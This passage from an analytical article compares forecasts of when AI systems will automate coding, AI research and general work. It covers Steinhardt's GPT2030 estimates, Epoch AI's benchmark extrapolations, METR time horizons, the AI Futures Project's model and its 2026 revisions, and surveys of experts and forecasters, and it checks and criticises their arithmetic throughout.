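He was less sure of his speed estimate. People think at roughly 380 words a minute by his measure, and in April 2023 GPT-4 produced about 370. GPT-3.5, a smaller model, produced 1,200. Larger models would be slower, but better hardware and software would make them faster, and after many hours studying the data he was still very unsure of the net effect. He settled on five times human speed because he expected little practical benefit beyond that.

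Unlike people, copies of a model can share what they learn directly. They have identical parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so a company can average what each copy has learned and apply the result to all of them. If a million copies each learn at human speed for a day, together they gain about 2,700 years of experience, which Steinhardt rounded down to 2,500. This estimate assumes that a million separate days of experience are as useful as a million days in sequence. Steinhardt cited evidence that training loses little efficiency when it processes very large batches of data at once, but that evidence came from ordinary training, where the data already exist.

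He was more cautious about independent work. He guessed that GPT2030 could run for several human-equivalent days before it needed a reset or outside correction. METR's time horizons reached that length in 2026, though only at a 50% success rate. In AI research, he expected GPT2030 to run experiments and write up the results by itself while people chose the direction and evaluated the results, which leaves it well short of a superhuman AI researcher.

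### Where 1.8 million years of work comes from

Training a model takes far more computation than running it, so a company that has just trained one has enough hardware to run a great many copies. Steinhardt measured this as the amount of human-speed work those copies could do with the computation used for training.

He began with GPT-3. OpenAI used about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train it, and it needs about 3.5 × 10¹¹ to process one token, which is a word or part of a word. The training budget would therefore pay for about 9 × 10¹¹ tokens. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute gets through about 500 tokens a minute:

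9 × 10¹¹ ÷ 500 = 1.8 × 10⁹ minutes ≈ 3,400 years

For 2030, he assumed a training run of 10²⁸ operations. This was the geometric mean of a published projection, 4.7 × 10²⁸, and a Metaculus estimate of 2.3 × 10²⁷. It is about 33,000 times the budget of GPT-3. According to the Chinchilla scaling law, a developer with a larger budget should increase the model's size and its training data equally, so each grows as the square root of the budget. The budget then rises 33,000-fold while the cost of each token rises only about 180-fold, which means that it buys about 180 times as much work. GPT-3 was also about four times too large for its budget by this standard, and correcting for that adds another factor of four:

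3,400 × 180 × 4 ≈ 2.5 million years

Steinhardt then allowed for a shortage of text. If developers could train only on high-quality writing, their datasets would grow about eightfold by 2030, and the factor of 180 would fall to eight. If they used models to generate extra training data, the additional expense would raise the factor to about 300. He thought the true value would probably be between 12 and 200, and took 100:

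3,400 × 100 × 4 ≈ 1.4 million years

His published figure is 1.8 million. He doesn't explain the difference, but it is small compared with his range of 0.4 to 10 million.

Each of these years is a calendar year of uninterrupted work. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year would need more than four years to match one of them, so 1.8 million years equals almost 8 million ordinary working years.

Steinhardt added that GPT2030 could do all this work in 2.4 months, because a copy that runs at five times human speed finishes a year's work in a fifth of a year. But speeding up each copy doesn't increase the total text the hardware can produce. The work uses as much computation as the training run did, so it takes about as long on the same hardware. Steinhardt's figure is therefore right only if the training run was about that short or the company has since acquired more chips. A run that short is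 realistic, since Epoch AI cites reports that leading training runs have settled at around two months. A company would need about 40 million full-time employees to do the same work in 2.4 months.

Steinhardt also concluded that 360,000 copies could each do a year's work in three days, but the forecast's own assumptions allow only 14,400. Under his rule, a company can give up some total output to make individual copies much faster, using the hardware for k³ copies to run one copy at k² times the speed. With k = 5, a copy goes from five times human speed to 125 times. Each fast copy replaces 125 slower ones, so hardware that runs 1.8 million copies at the lower speed could run only 14,400 at the higher one.

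This arithmetic does not measure the quality of the work. A million years of effort is most useful on problems that can be split into pieces that are easy to check, such as formal proofs. Extra copies help much less in a research programme where each experiment depends on the previous one.

### Epoch AI's benchmark projections

Epoch AI took a narrower approach in a report two years later. It extrapolated scores on existing benchmarks, then considered what a system that could pass them would be useful for. Google DeepMind, which develops AI and has a commercial interest in the findings, commissioned the report. Epoch AI states that the views and conclusions are the authors' own.

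For each scientific field, Epoch AI chose benchmarks that resemble useful work and collected scores from leaderboards and company announcements. It kept only the models that were probably the best when they came out. It rescaled the scores so that 0 meant random guessing and 1 meant a perfect result, then fitted an S-shaped curve to them over time. The curve doesn't account for computing power, data or training methods, so it will be right only if the causes of past progress continue to have the same combined effect.

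| Benchmark | What it tests | Solved, if the trend holds |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real, mostly small software problems | 2026 |
| RE-Bench | AI research engineering tasks of about eight hours | 2027 |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics with answers that are easy to check | As early as 2027 |
| PoseBusters | Predicting how small molecules attach to proteins | Within a few years of 2025 |
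| ProtocolQA, without multiple-choice answers | Questions about laboratory procedures | By 2030, with large uncertainty |

Epoch AI concluded that by 2030 AI would be able to fix software bugs, add features and solve difficult scientific programming problems by itself, as long as the problem was well defined. It made no projection for large open-ended projects, such as building a new database from a general description, because it found no benchmark that properly covered them.

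For mathematics, it predicted a research assistant that could fill in proof sketches, find relevant results and help to formalise proofs. This projection was less confident than the one for software because mathematical benchmarks are less like the profession's daily work than software benchmarks are. Most FrontierMath problems have a number or a simple expression as their answer, which a system may sometimes find by brute force without the reasoning that the problem's author intended. Even so, the extrapolation implied faster progress than experts expected. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which Bengio and colleagues cite, experts gave even odds that AI would score 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030 on the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath. Systems released in 2026 have already exceeded both scores.

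Epoch AI made no projection for AI proving a substantial new theorem without help. Its report called this plausible before 2030, but larger models had not yet made much progress on it in September 2025. AI-assisted proofs of well-known open problems followed about a year later, and benchmark trends had given little warning of them. Epoch AI's projections, which it had described as a fairly conservative baseline, proved conservative in this case.

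In biology, Epoch AI distinguished desk work from laboratory work. It expected AI to answer open-ended questions about experimental procedures by 2030, and to improve predictions of how molecules behave. Progress in predicting whether any two proteins will interact was much harder to forecast, because existing methods produced many false positives and new data would require costly experiments.

Epoch AI expected AI assistants to raise researchers' productivity by at least 10% to 20% on work that does not involve experiments, which is a surprisingly small gain. It based the figure on trials of Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, and said that later tools could have a larger effect. A shorter version of the report, *What will AI look like in 2030?*, omits the words "at minimum" and predicts an eventual gain of 10% to 20%, so anyone who reads only that version will mistake a lower bound for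 a central forecast. The evidence behind the estimate was also mixed. Six of seven studies found that AI increased programmers' speed or output by 20% to 70%, but the seventh, arguably the most thorough, found a slowdown of about 20%.

Epoch AI also warned that AI's effects may arrive well after its abilities. A new drug typically spends eight years in trials and approval, so companies had already begun testing most of the drugs that will reach patients by 2030. Few if any of those drugs will have benefited from the AI tools of 2025. Software will change sooner because programmers can test a result quickly and most mistakes do little harm. Mathematicians can check results too, but they may have to write many more formal proofs to keep up with the volume of AI-generated work.

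### Four scenarios and a projection of days-long tasks

The *International AI Safety Report* came out in February 2026, with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. Bengio and colleagues worked on its section on 2030 with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which had developed four scenarios.

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical parallel |
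|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly do tasks that take people hours, but make mistakes and need substantial human help | Passenger aircraft, whose speed levelled off around 1960 |
| Progress slows | Useful assistants that can operate a computer and correct some of their errors, but do not learn new skills well | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Expert collaborators that can do many month-long professional tasks on a computer, under high-level human direction | Moore's law, the doubling of chips' computing power about every two years |
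| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks and pursue broad goals independently | DNA sequencing, which improved faster than exponentially from 2000 to 2020 |

Bengio and colleagues call all four possibilities plausible and find little agreement among experts about which is most likely. They give no probabilities, so "progress continues" is not the default. The stall they describe would have begun soon after 2025. Measurements from 2026 are already evidence against a stall that early, though progress could still stall later.

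In their best-known projection, Bengio and colleagues extend METR's time horizons to estimate that AI systems could complete well-specified software tasks lasting several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. They assume an 80% success rate, a starting horizon of about 30 minutes and a doubling time of seven months. They caution that 80% is probably too low for unsupervised use in many professions, and that the tests leave out much of what makes real software work difficult, such as missing information and the need to coordinate with others.

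"By 2030" is imprecise when a quantity grows this fast. If the horizon was 30 minutes in November 2025 and doubles every seven months, it would reach about 70 hours in January 2030, or nearly nine eight-hour days. By that December it would be about 210 hours, or five working weeks. "Several days" therefore fits the start of the year, but by the end the horizon would be closer to the month-long tasks in the "progress continues" scenario.

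The seven-month rate was already out of date when the projection appeared. In its January 2026 update, METR found that horizons had doubled every 131 days among models released since 2023. Even on the older set of tasks, those models' horizons had doubled every 165 days, or about five and a half months. Both rates are for the 50% horizon, but the 80% horizon has grown at a similar pace.

Models have since moved ahead of the projection. At a seven-month doubling time, the 80% horizon should have been about 40 minutes in February 2026. METR's corrected estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, was 70 minutes. From there, the horizon will reach a 40-hour working week in early 2029 if it doubles every seven months, or around the end of 2027 if it doubles every 131 days.

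*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information on the November update from Kinniment and colleagues. According to this account, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months. Faisal gives no success rate, and METR's headline figures are normally 50% horizons, so the account does not establish that the forecast for 2030 has already come true. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon about ten times as long as its 80% horizon. If the working-week figure is a 50% horizon and the same ratio applies to GPT-6 Astra, its 80% horizon would be about four hours.

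A four-hour horizon would still be about three times what the seven-month trend implied for September 2026, when OpenAI released the model, putting progress almost a year ahead of that trend. It would also fit the first part of the projection, which was several hours by 2027. These comparisons use METR's test tasks, however, and Naam reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon on its internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026.

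### Why a baseline gives no date for AGI

Steinhardt, Epoch AI, and Bengio and colleagues all forecast that AI will be able to do certain kinds of work by about 2030 if current trends hold. The benchmarks would have to cover everything that matters in skilled work, and AI would have to overcome its remaining weaknesses on the same schedule, for these forecasts to imply that AGI will arrive by then, as readers often conclude.

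Epoch AI says its method cannot show when AI will match a skilled person at every cognitive task. Existing benchmarks may leave out the tasks that are hardest for AI, and on some tasks there was no progress to measure. In September 2025, leading systems still made things up, used long documents poorly and struggled to act independently in the real world. Epoch AI could not tell which of these weaknesses had a common cause, so it didn't know how many separate problems researchers had left to solve or how long each would take.

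Steinhardt similarly warned against imagining GPT2030 as a person who works very fast, because it would be excellent at some tasks that people find hard and poor at some that they find easy. In the OECD scenarios, people still set the direction if present trends continue. AI becomes comparable to a human remote worker only if progress accelerates, which requires major algorithmic breakthroughs and growing help from AI in developing its successors.

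Epoch AI intended its projections as a minimum. They leave open how much more will happen, so they do not count as evidence against AGI by 2030.

Superhuman mathematics could arrive well before AGI. In *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, Hilton considers it plausible that for several years in the late 2020s and early 2030s AI will be vastly superhuman in mathematics and other formal fields but worse than people at most office jobs. World economic growth might then remain below 10% a year. He reaches this view without assuming that AI speeds up its own development.

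## The view that progress speeds up before 2030

Steady-trend projections assume that the causes of past AI progress will keep driving it at the same pace. Some forecasters think one of these causes, the contribution of AI systems to AI research, is about to become much stronger. AI companies make progress by writing code, running experiments and deciding what to try next, and AI systems already do part of this work. If their share grows, research will go faster and produce better AI systems, which will speed up research again, a process called recursive self-improvement. The measured rate of progress comes mostly from years when people did nearly all the research, so these forecasters treat it as a minimum and think that extending it gives dates that are too late.

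A milestone that is four years away at the old rate arrives in 28 months if the pace rises to 1.7 times the old one and stays there. If the pace instead starts at the old rate and doubles smoothly every year, T years bring as much progress as (2^T − 1)/ln 2 years at the old rate, and the milestone arrives in about 23 months.

We can treat the past rate of progress as a minimum only if the causes of progress other than AI don't weaken. Slower growth in computing power or increasingly hard research problems could cancel out the help from AI.

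### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project has turned this argument into a model that simulates many futures, each with different values for the uncertain quantities. Progress in the model depends on effective compute, the computation used to train an AI system multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use it. A company can raise effective compute tenfold by using ten times as much hardware or by finding an algorithm that needs a tenth of the computation for the same result. The modellers assume that each tenfold increase adds a fixed number of points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

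*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* divides the rest into three stages, beginning with the automation of coding. Each simulation sets a level of effective compute at which AI becomes an automated coder. Until then, people and AI share the coding, and the model combines their work into one total. More coding labour speeds up software research, which raises effective compute. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-curve with a ceiling slightly above 100%, because with a ceiling of exactly 100% there would always be some important task that people did better.

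The next stage automates research taste, the skill of choosing useful experiments. Fast coders are of limited use if a company lacks the hardware to run more experiments, so choosing the right ones matters a great deal. The model depends on estimates of how quickly AI's taste improves and how much good taste helps. Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, estimates that a top researcher has about a fourfold advantage over a median one. When AI is good enough at both coding and taste, it becomes a superhuman AI researcher.

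In the last stage, these AI researchers build their successors. The next milestone is "top-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI), which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, followed by superintelligence, which is much better than the best humans at those tasks. In August 2026 the modellers added a delay to this stage, because a company has to train a new system before it can benefit from a better algorithm. The delay made very fast takeoffs less likely.

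The model doesn't include AI systems that design better chips or speed up chip production, so Lifland shortens the last stage by his own judgement. His colleague Brendan Halstead caps its length in many simulations for the same reason, but he imposes a minimum of six months in a quarter of them, in case research has slow steps that the model leaves out.

### Three ways to date the automated coder

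The dates depend heavily on how much effective compute an automated coder needs. Nobody can measure that directly, so the modellers estimate it with anchors, which are quantities with known trends. They extend each trend until it reaches the level they would expect of an automated coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) combines three anchors, and each author chooses their own weights.

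| Anchor | What the modellers extend | Weaknesses they admit |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | The length of coding task that AI completes | No one knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one is enough |
| Coding uplift | How many times faster engineers at AI companies work with AI | Present uplift is hard to measure, and staff probably overestimate it |
| Revenue | The annualized revenue of the leading AI developer | Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power goes to customers |

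The time horizon is easier to measure than uplift, but converting it into a date takes a lot of judgement. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The AI Futures Project lists this change among four reasons for his earlier date. At a four-month doubling time, it brings the date forward by about six months.

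People also disagree about whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of 70 minutes in February 2026. If that doubled every four months, it would reach a working year in September 2029. Kokotajlo's median forecast in April was mid-2028, presumably in large part because he expects doubling times to get shorter.

The revenue anchor uses the past relationship between revenue and the capability index, in which revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points. In August the index was rising by about 15 points a year, which would imply tenfold revenue growth each year. The modellers expect revenue growth to slow soon and use a current rate of five- to sevenfold a year. They then have to guess how much the leading company will earn when it first has an automated coder.

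They give uplift the most weight because the level required is clearest. An AI that can replace all the engineers should make coding many times faster, but it is much less clear what time horizon or revenue such an AI would have.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three anchors gave him nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one person chose the inputs for all three anchors and they all feed into the same model of effective compute. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the modellers acknowledge that they may have chosen values that confirmed their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results first. Lifland did look at the output of a simplified uplift model before he set his uplift values.

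### A worked example of coding uplift

An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference to an engineer's speed, so the quantity to extrapolate is uplift minus 1. If it doubles every d months, the time needed to go from an uplift of u₀ to an uplift of u₁ is

t = d × log₂((u₁ − 1)/(u₀ − 1))

In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 and a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1. At that rate, uplift would reach 10 in about 16 months, because uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 9, which takes 3.17 doublings. Kokotajlo thought that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of about 20, which uplift would reach after 21 months, in May 2028.

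The answer is sensitive to the starting value, which is the uplift in August 2026. METR's trial with programmers found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. In an Anthropic staff survey from April 2026, the geometric mean of the reported uplifts was 4. The table changes only the starting value and keeps the other two estimates fixed.

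| Uplift in August 2026 | Months to an uplift of 20 | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |
| 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| 2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 4 | 13 | September 2027 |

Disagreement about how useful AI is today therefore moves the date by more than two and a half years.

The doubling time is uncertain too. Anthropic's surveys showed uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 doubled about every two months. The modellers lengthened this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought progress felt slower. If he had used 3.5 months and kept his other estimates, the automated coder would arrive in November 2027. Staff may well exaggerate how much AI helps them, but that would distort the doubling time only if they exaggerated more in later surveys.

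### From AI 2027 to the forecasts of August 2026

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is a detailed story about how AI development might go. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, *Introducing AI 2027*, coding agents in the story become good enough in 2027 to speed up AI research substantially, AI passes the human level in the middle of that year, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028.

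At the end of the scenario, research moves 2,500 times faster than it would without AI, so a decade of progress takes a day or two. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* gives one way to reach that number. AI researchers might choose experiments ten times better, learn five times as much from each one, avoid bugs that would have wasted half of them, and use 25 times less computing power per experiment. These gains multiply to 2,500, though any one of them would be a remarkable achievement.

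The scenario also requires AI's weaker abilities to catch up with its stronger ones. Lifland argued that AI would have to acquire judgement, such as noticing when an approach isn't working, to handle large coding projects, and that this judgement would carry over to other jobs. If it doesn't, an automated coder could arrive long before a superhuman AI researcher.

The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, though their medians were somewhat later, because AGI could arrive decades after the most likely year but only a few years before it. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030, while the team's model at the time gave December 2028. The title nevertheless led many readers to think that the authors expected AGI in 2027.

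In December 2025 the team replaced that model with one that put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one had. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, much of the change came from lower expectations of how far AI would speed up research before it could automate all coding. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* described the change as a delay to a "doom timeline" and quoted Kokotajlo's new estimate of "around 2030". The team responded in January that it had never been confident of 2027, according to Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*.

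The dates then moved earlier again. The table gives the authors' median dates, except in the last row, where all of them considered arrival in 2027 likely.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | | 2030 | |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | | |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | | |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
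| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 | |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

The August medians don't show how much the forecasters differed in their uncertainty. Kokotajlo gave the automated coder a 90% chance of arriving by April 2030. Lifland's 90% date was October 2070, partly because he allowed for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. Halstead's was January 2050.

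In August the authors also clarified what they were forecasting. Some of them had assumed that no government would slow AI down, while their documentation implied that they had allowed for such delays. They decided that all their dates would assume development as fast as is technically feasible, so the dates would be later if governments or companies slowed it down.

### The forecast of 10 November 2026

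Less than three months later, the forecasts changed sharply. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, wrote that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, depending on the author. Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI.

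They took this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times faster. That is a bigger effect than making the staff work 1.7 times faster, because research also needs computing power for experiments. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, which was the most aggressive.

The authors then estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways.

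| Method | What it extends or assumes | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent rate of progress, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Exponential growth in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | The growing speed-up from each extra point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
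| Tom Davidson's toy model | A feedback loop that better software can sustain by itself | During 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Only the simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

Most of these six dates fall in 2027, but they are not all independent, because several depend on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic and its staff report about their own work. If Anthropic's recent pace is a temporary burst, or if METR overestimated it, several of the dates are too early. METR said it would not be surprised if the true pace were anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times the historical rate. At the lower end, the August forecasts would need much less revision.

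The research-taste estimate makes the least dramatic assumption, since it needs only the current pace to last about another year, without further speed-up from automation. But it depends on how good AI's taste already is. Halstead had cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in August that put Claude Opus 5 level with expert humans, though on tasks with verifiable outcomes. In real research, it may take months to find out whether someone chose the right experiment.

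The February 2027 date is harder to trust. The authors got it by keeping only the simulations that showed a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026, which were a small and unusual minority. In a typical one of these, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. When a model assigns such a low probability to what then happens, the model may be wrong, and the few simulations that match may be a poor guide to the following months. The authors looked for the cause of the error and reached no strong conclusion. They also tried requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, which gave a later date.

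They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought it very unlikely that any error would overturn the main conclusion.

### Others who expect a speed-up

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, reached a similar view that month. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as giving "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. Christiano uses "superintelligence" to mean AI systems that are much better than people at almost everything. His estimate is close to the bottom of the AI Futures Project's range for TED-AI, which covers a slightly longer period.

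According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), Christiano used three public lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November to put the chance of sustained acceleration at about two-thirds, up from 50% two months earlier, based on low-confidence data. He cited a Center for AI Safety test built from freelance jobs that take about ten hours. The share of jobs that AI systems completed acceptably had risen from under 2% to around 40% in a year. If the log-odds rose by the same amount again, the share would reach about 96% a year later. This rise does not show that progress is accelerating, because scores normally climb fastest in the middle of an S-curve.

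His other main evidence came from mathematics, where he thought AI had contributed to more progress in October than in the previous decade. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he asked what would happen if the same happened in machine learning. He accepted that machine learning is messier and that computing power limits its experiments more. But AI companies are also investing heavily in automating it. He expected progress to slow eventually, but saw no evidence that it would in the next four years.

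Christiano did not derive his probabilities from a quantitative model. In the first lecture, reproduced in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he said that any number for the risk of an AI takeover would be a subjective opinion. He also relied partly on the same METR assessment as the AI Futures Project, so his forecast adds an experienced researcher's judgement more than new evidence.

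In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it aimed to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also said that, by its own measurements, it had reached an earlier goal, an "automated research intern" that does well-defined tasks lasting a few days under human direction. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people still had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. A company's target is weaker evidence than a forecast, because an ambitious target can attract staff and investors even if the company misses it.

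A joint paper from September 2026 is more cautious. It has more than 20 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. According to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (2026), they wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. Progress would not have to speed up for that to happen. Three months of work is about 500 hours, or 5.4 doublings from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February 2026. With a steady doubling time of about five months, the horizon would reach 500 hours by mid-2028, at least on the kind of task that METR sets and at a 50% success rate.

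Some people who expect a feedback loop give later dates. Ryan Greenblatt, whose estimate of AI's effect on research Kokotajlo used in August, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he expected full automation of AI research around 2030 or 2031. He thought AI that beats people at any job would probably follow within a year, but his median for it was about 2033 because the wait could be much longer. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, predicts AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*.

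Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, agrees that the new evidence points to earlier dates but thinks some people have overreacted. In his November 2026 post on the revised timelines, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. If nobody slowed development and nothing close to such a researcher existed by the end of 2028, he would be surprised but not shocked. He points out that the measurements are noisy, and that a small error in the rate of acceleration can change the forecast date a lot.

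He also argues that METR's report mostly confirmed what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their own progress, so forecasters should have updated their dates months before they did. If he is right, part of November's jump was a late correction rather than a response to news. Lifland's median date for the superhuman AI researcher became about three years earlier in less than three months. In August, Lifland had given the automated coder, an easier target, only a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027.

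## The view that these abilities come later

Large surveys of AI researchers and forecasters produce much later dates than the AI Futures Project does, often in the 2040s or 2050s. Some respondents expect AI to improve more slowly than it has recently. Others may expect fast progress but are answering about a harder target, such as an AI that can do every office job. Only the expectation of slower progress conflicts with the trends. A median date alone doesn't show which of these it reflects, so interpreting it requires knowing the exact question asked.

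### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The best recent source for later dates is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute surveyed its panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists, members of the public and "superforecasters", who predicted world events unusually well in earlier tournaments.

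The panellists estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of them would agree that AGI exists. AGI here means an AI system on sale to customers that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The comparison is with how well people did those tasks in 2025, and running the system can cost at most five times as much as the human labour.

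This is a much harder target than a superhuman AI researcher. An AI that secretly automated all of one company's research would not count, because nobody could buy it and it might still be poor at law or accounting. A footnote defines the milestone differently, as a commercial system that beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That definition raises the standard on each task but allows AI to fail at some tasks.

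The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100. The institute then asked when this would happen, assuming it does, and the median answer was 2050. This median is conditional, so it covers only the futures in which AGI arrives before 2100 and leaves out the other 20%. The overall chance by a given year is the conditional chance multiplied by 80%.

| By | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
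|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The experts therefore gave AGI about a 40% chance of arriving by 2050. A straight line between the 2050 and 2065 figures puts the overall 50% date at about 2057. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate questions. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a slightly earlier conditional median of 2047.

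On average, the panel's experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as the invention of agriculture, compared with a roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The comparison is loose because the first figure is an average and the second comes from medians, but it suggests that some panellists expect enormous changes from systems that fall short of the AGI definition.

The panel also forecast when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success, an ability that METR measures. The median expert gave even odds that this would happen by 2030. Superforecasters said 2028, and the public said 2037. When the survey opened, the best AI could complete 1.5-hour tasks at that success rate. If that task length doubled only every seven months, METR's older and slower rate, it would pass eight hours around September 2027. The experts therefore expected progress to slow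 markedly on a target no harder than METR's own.

The median expert expected the 80% horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, near the end of the survey, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 3 hours 6 minutes, already close to that forecast. Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress more than AI experts had.

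### What AI researchers said in December 2024

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has surveyed researchers since 2016 about the arrival of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the fourth survey, carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 responses remained after AI Impacts removed people invited by mistake.

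Their combined answers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2042, five years earlier than in the previous survey. The 2016 estimate was 2061. Over eight years, the expected wait fell by 27 years, from 45 to 18. Changed opinions account for 19 years of that fall, and the passage of time accounts for the other eight.

AI Impacts also asks when machines will be able to do every occupation. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every job made up of those tasks, so this date should be no later than the first. In each of the last three rounds, respondents have put it decades later.

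| Survey | 50% date for every task | 50% date for every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

Portfolio reports that the survey team does not know why the gap is so large, though they think the different definitions and wording may contribute. A harder target cannot explain the gap. People may picture something more remote when they think about surgeons and shop assistants losing their jobs than when they think about "tasks", or they may struggle to ignore the obstacles to actually replacing workers.

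AI Impacts also varies how it asks for a date. It asks some respondents for the year in which the chance will reach 10%, 50% or 90%, and others for the chance by certain years. Sarma and colleagues report that such framing effects can move the estimate by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) used nearly the same questions as the 2016 and 2022 rounds, so most of the framing effects should cancel out in comparisons between rounds. This makes the five-year shift since 2023 more informative than the date of 2042.

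The survey appeared 21 months after researchers answered it. That delay matters a great deal for forecasting dates, although Portfolio suggests it doesn't make the survey less important. When the researchers answered, the leading model in METR's series was o1, with a 50% horizon of about 40 minutes. Fourteen months later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. The survey is a good record of what published researchers thought at the end of 2024, but a poor guide to what they think now. It probably also includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less at academic venues than they used to.

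### The Metaculus questions

The Metaculus medians are more recent than either survey. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed a median of August 2028 for the first "weakly general" AI (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the "first general AI system" (about 1,900). The median for general AI had moved only slightly since the start of the year, when it was about 2033. Both medians predate METR's report of 5 November on Anthropic.

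Metaculus defines weakly general AI as a single system that can do four tasks, none of which requires original research. The system must pass a fairly easy version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation. It must also resolve ambiguous sentences, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and learn to explore the old video game Montezuma's Revenge.

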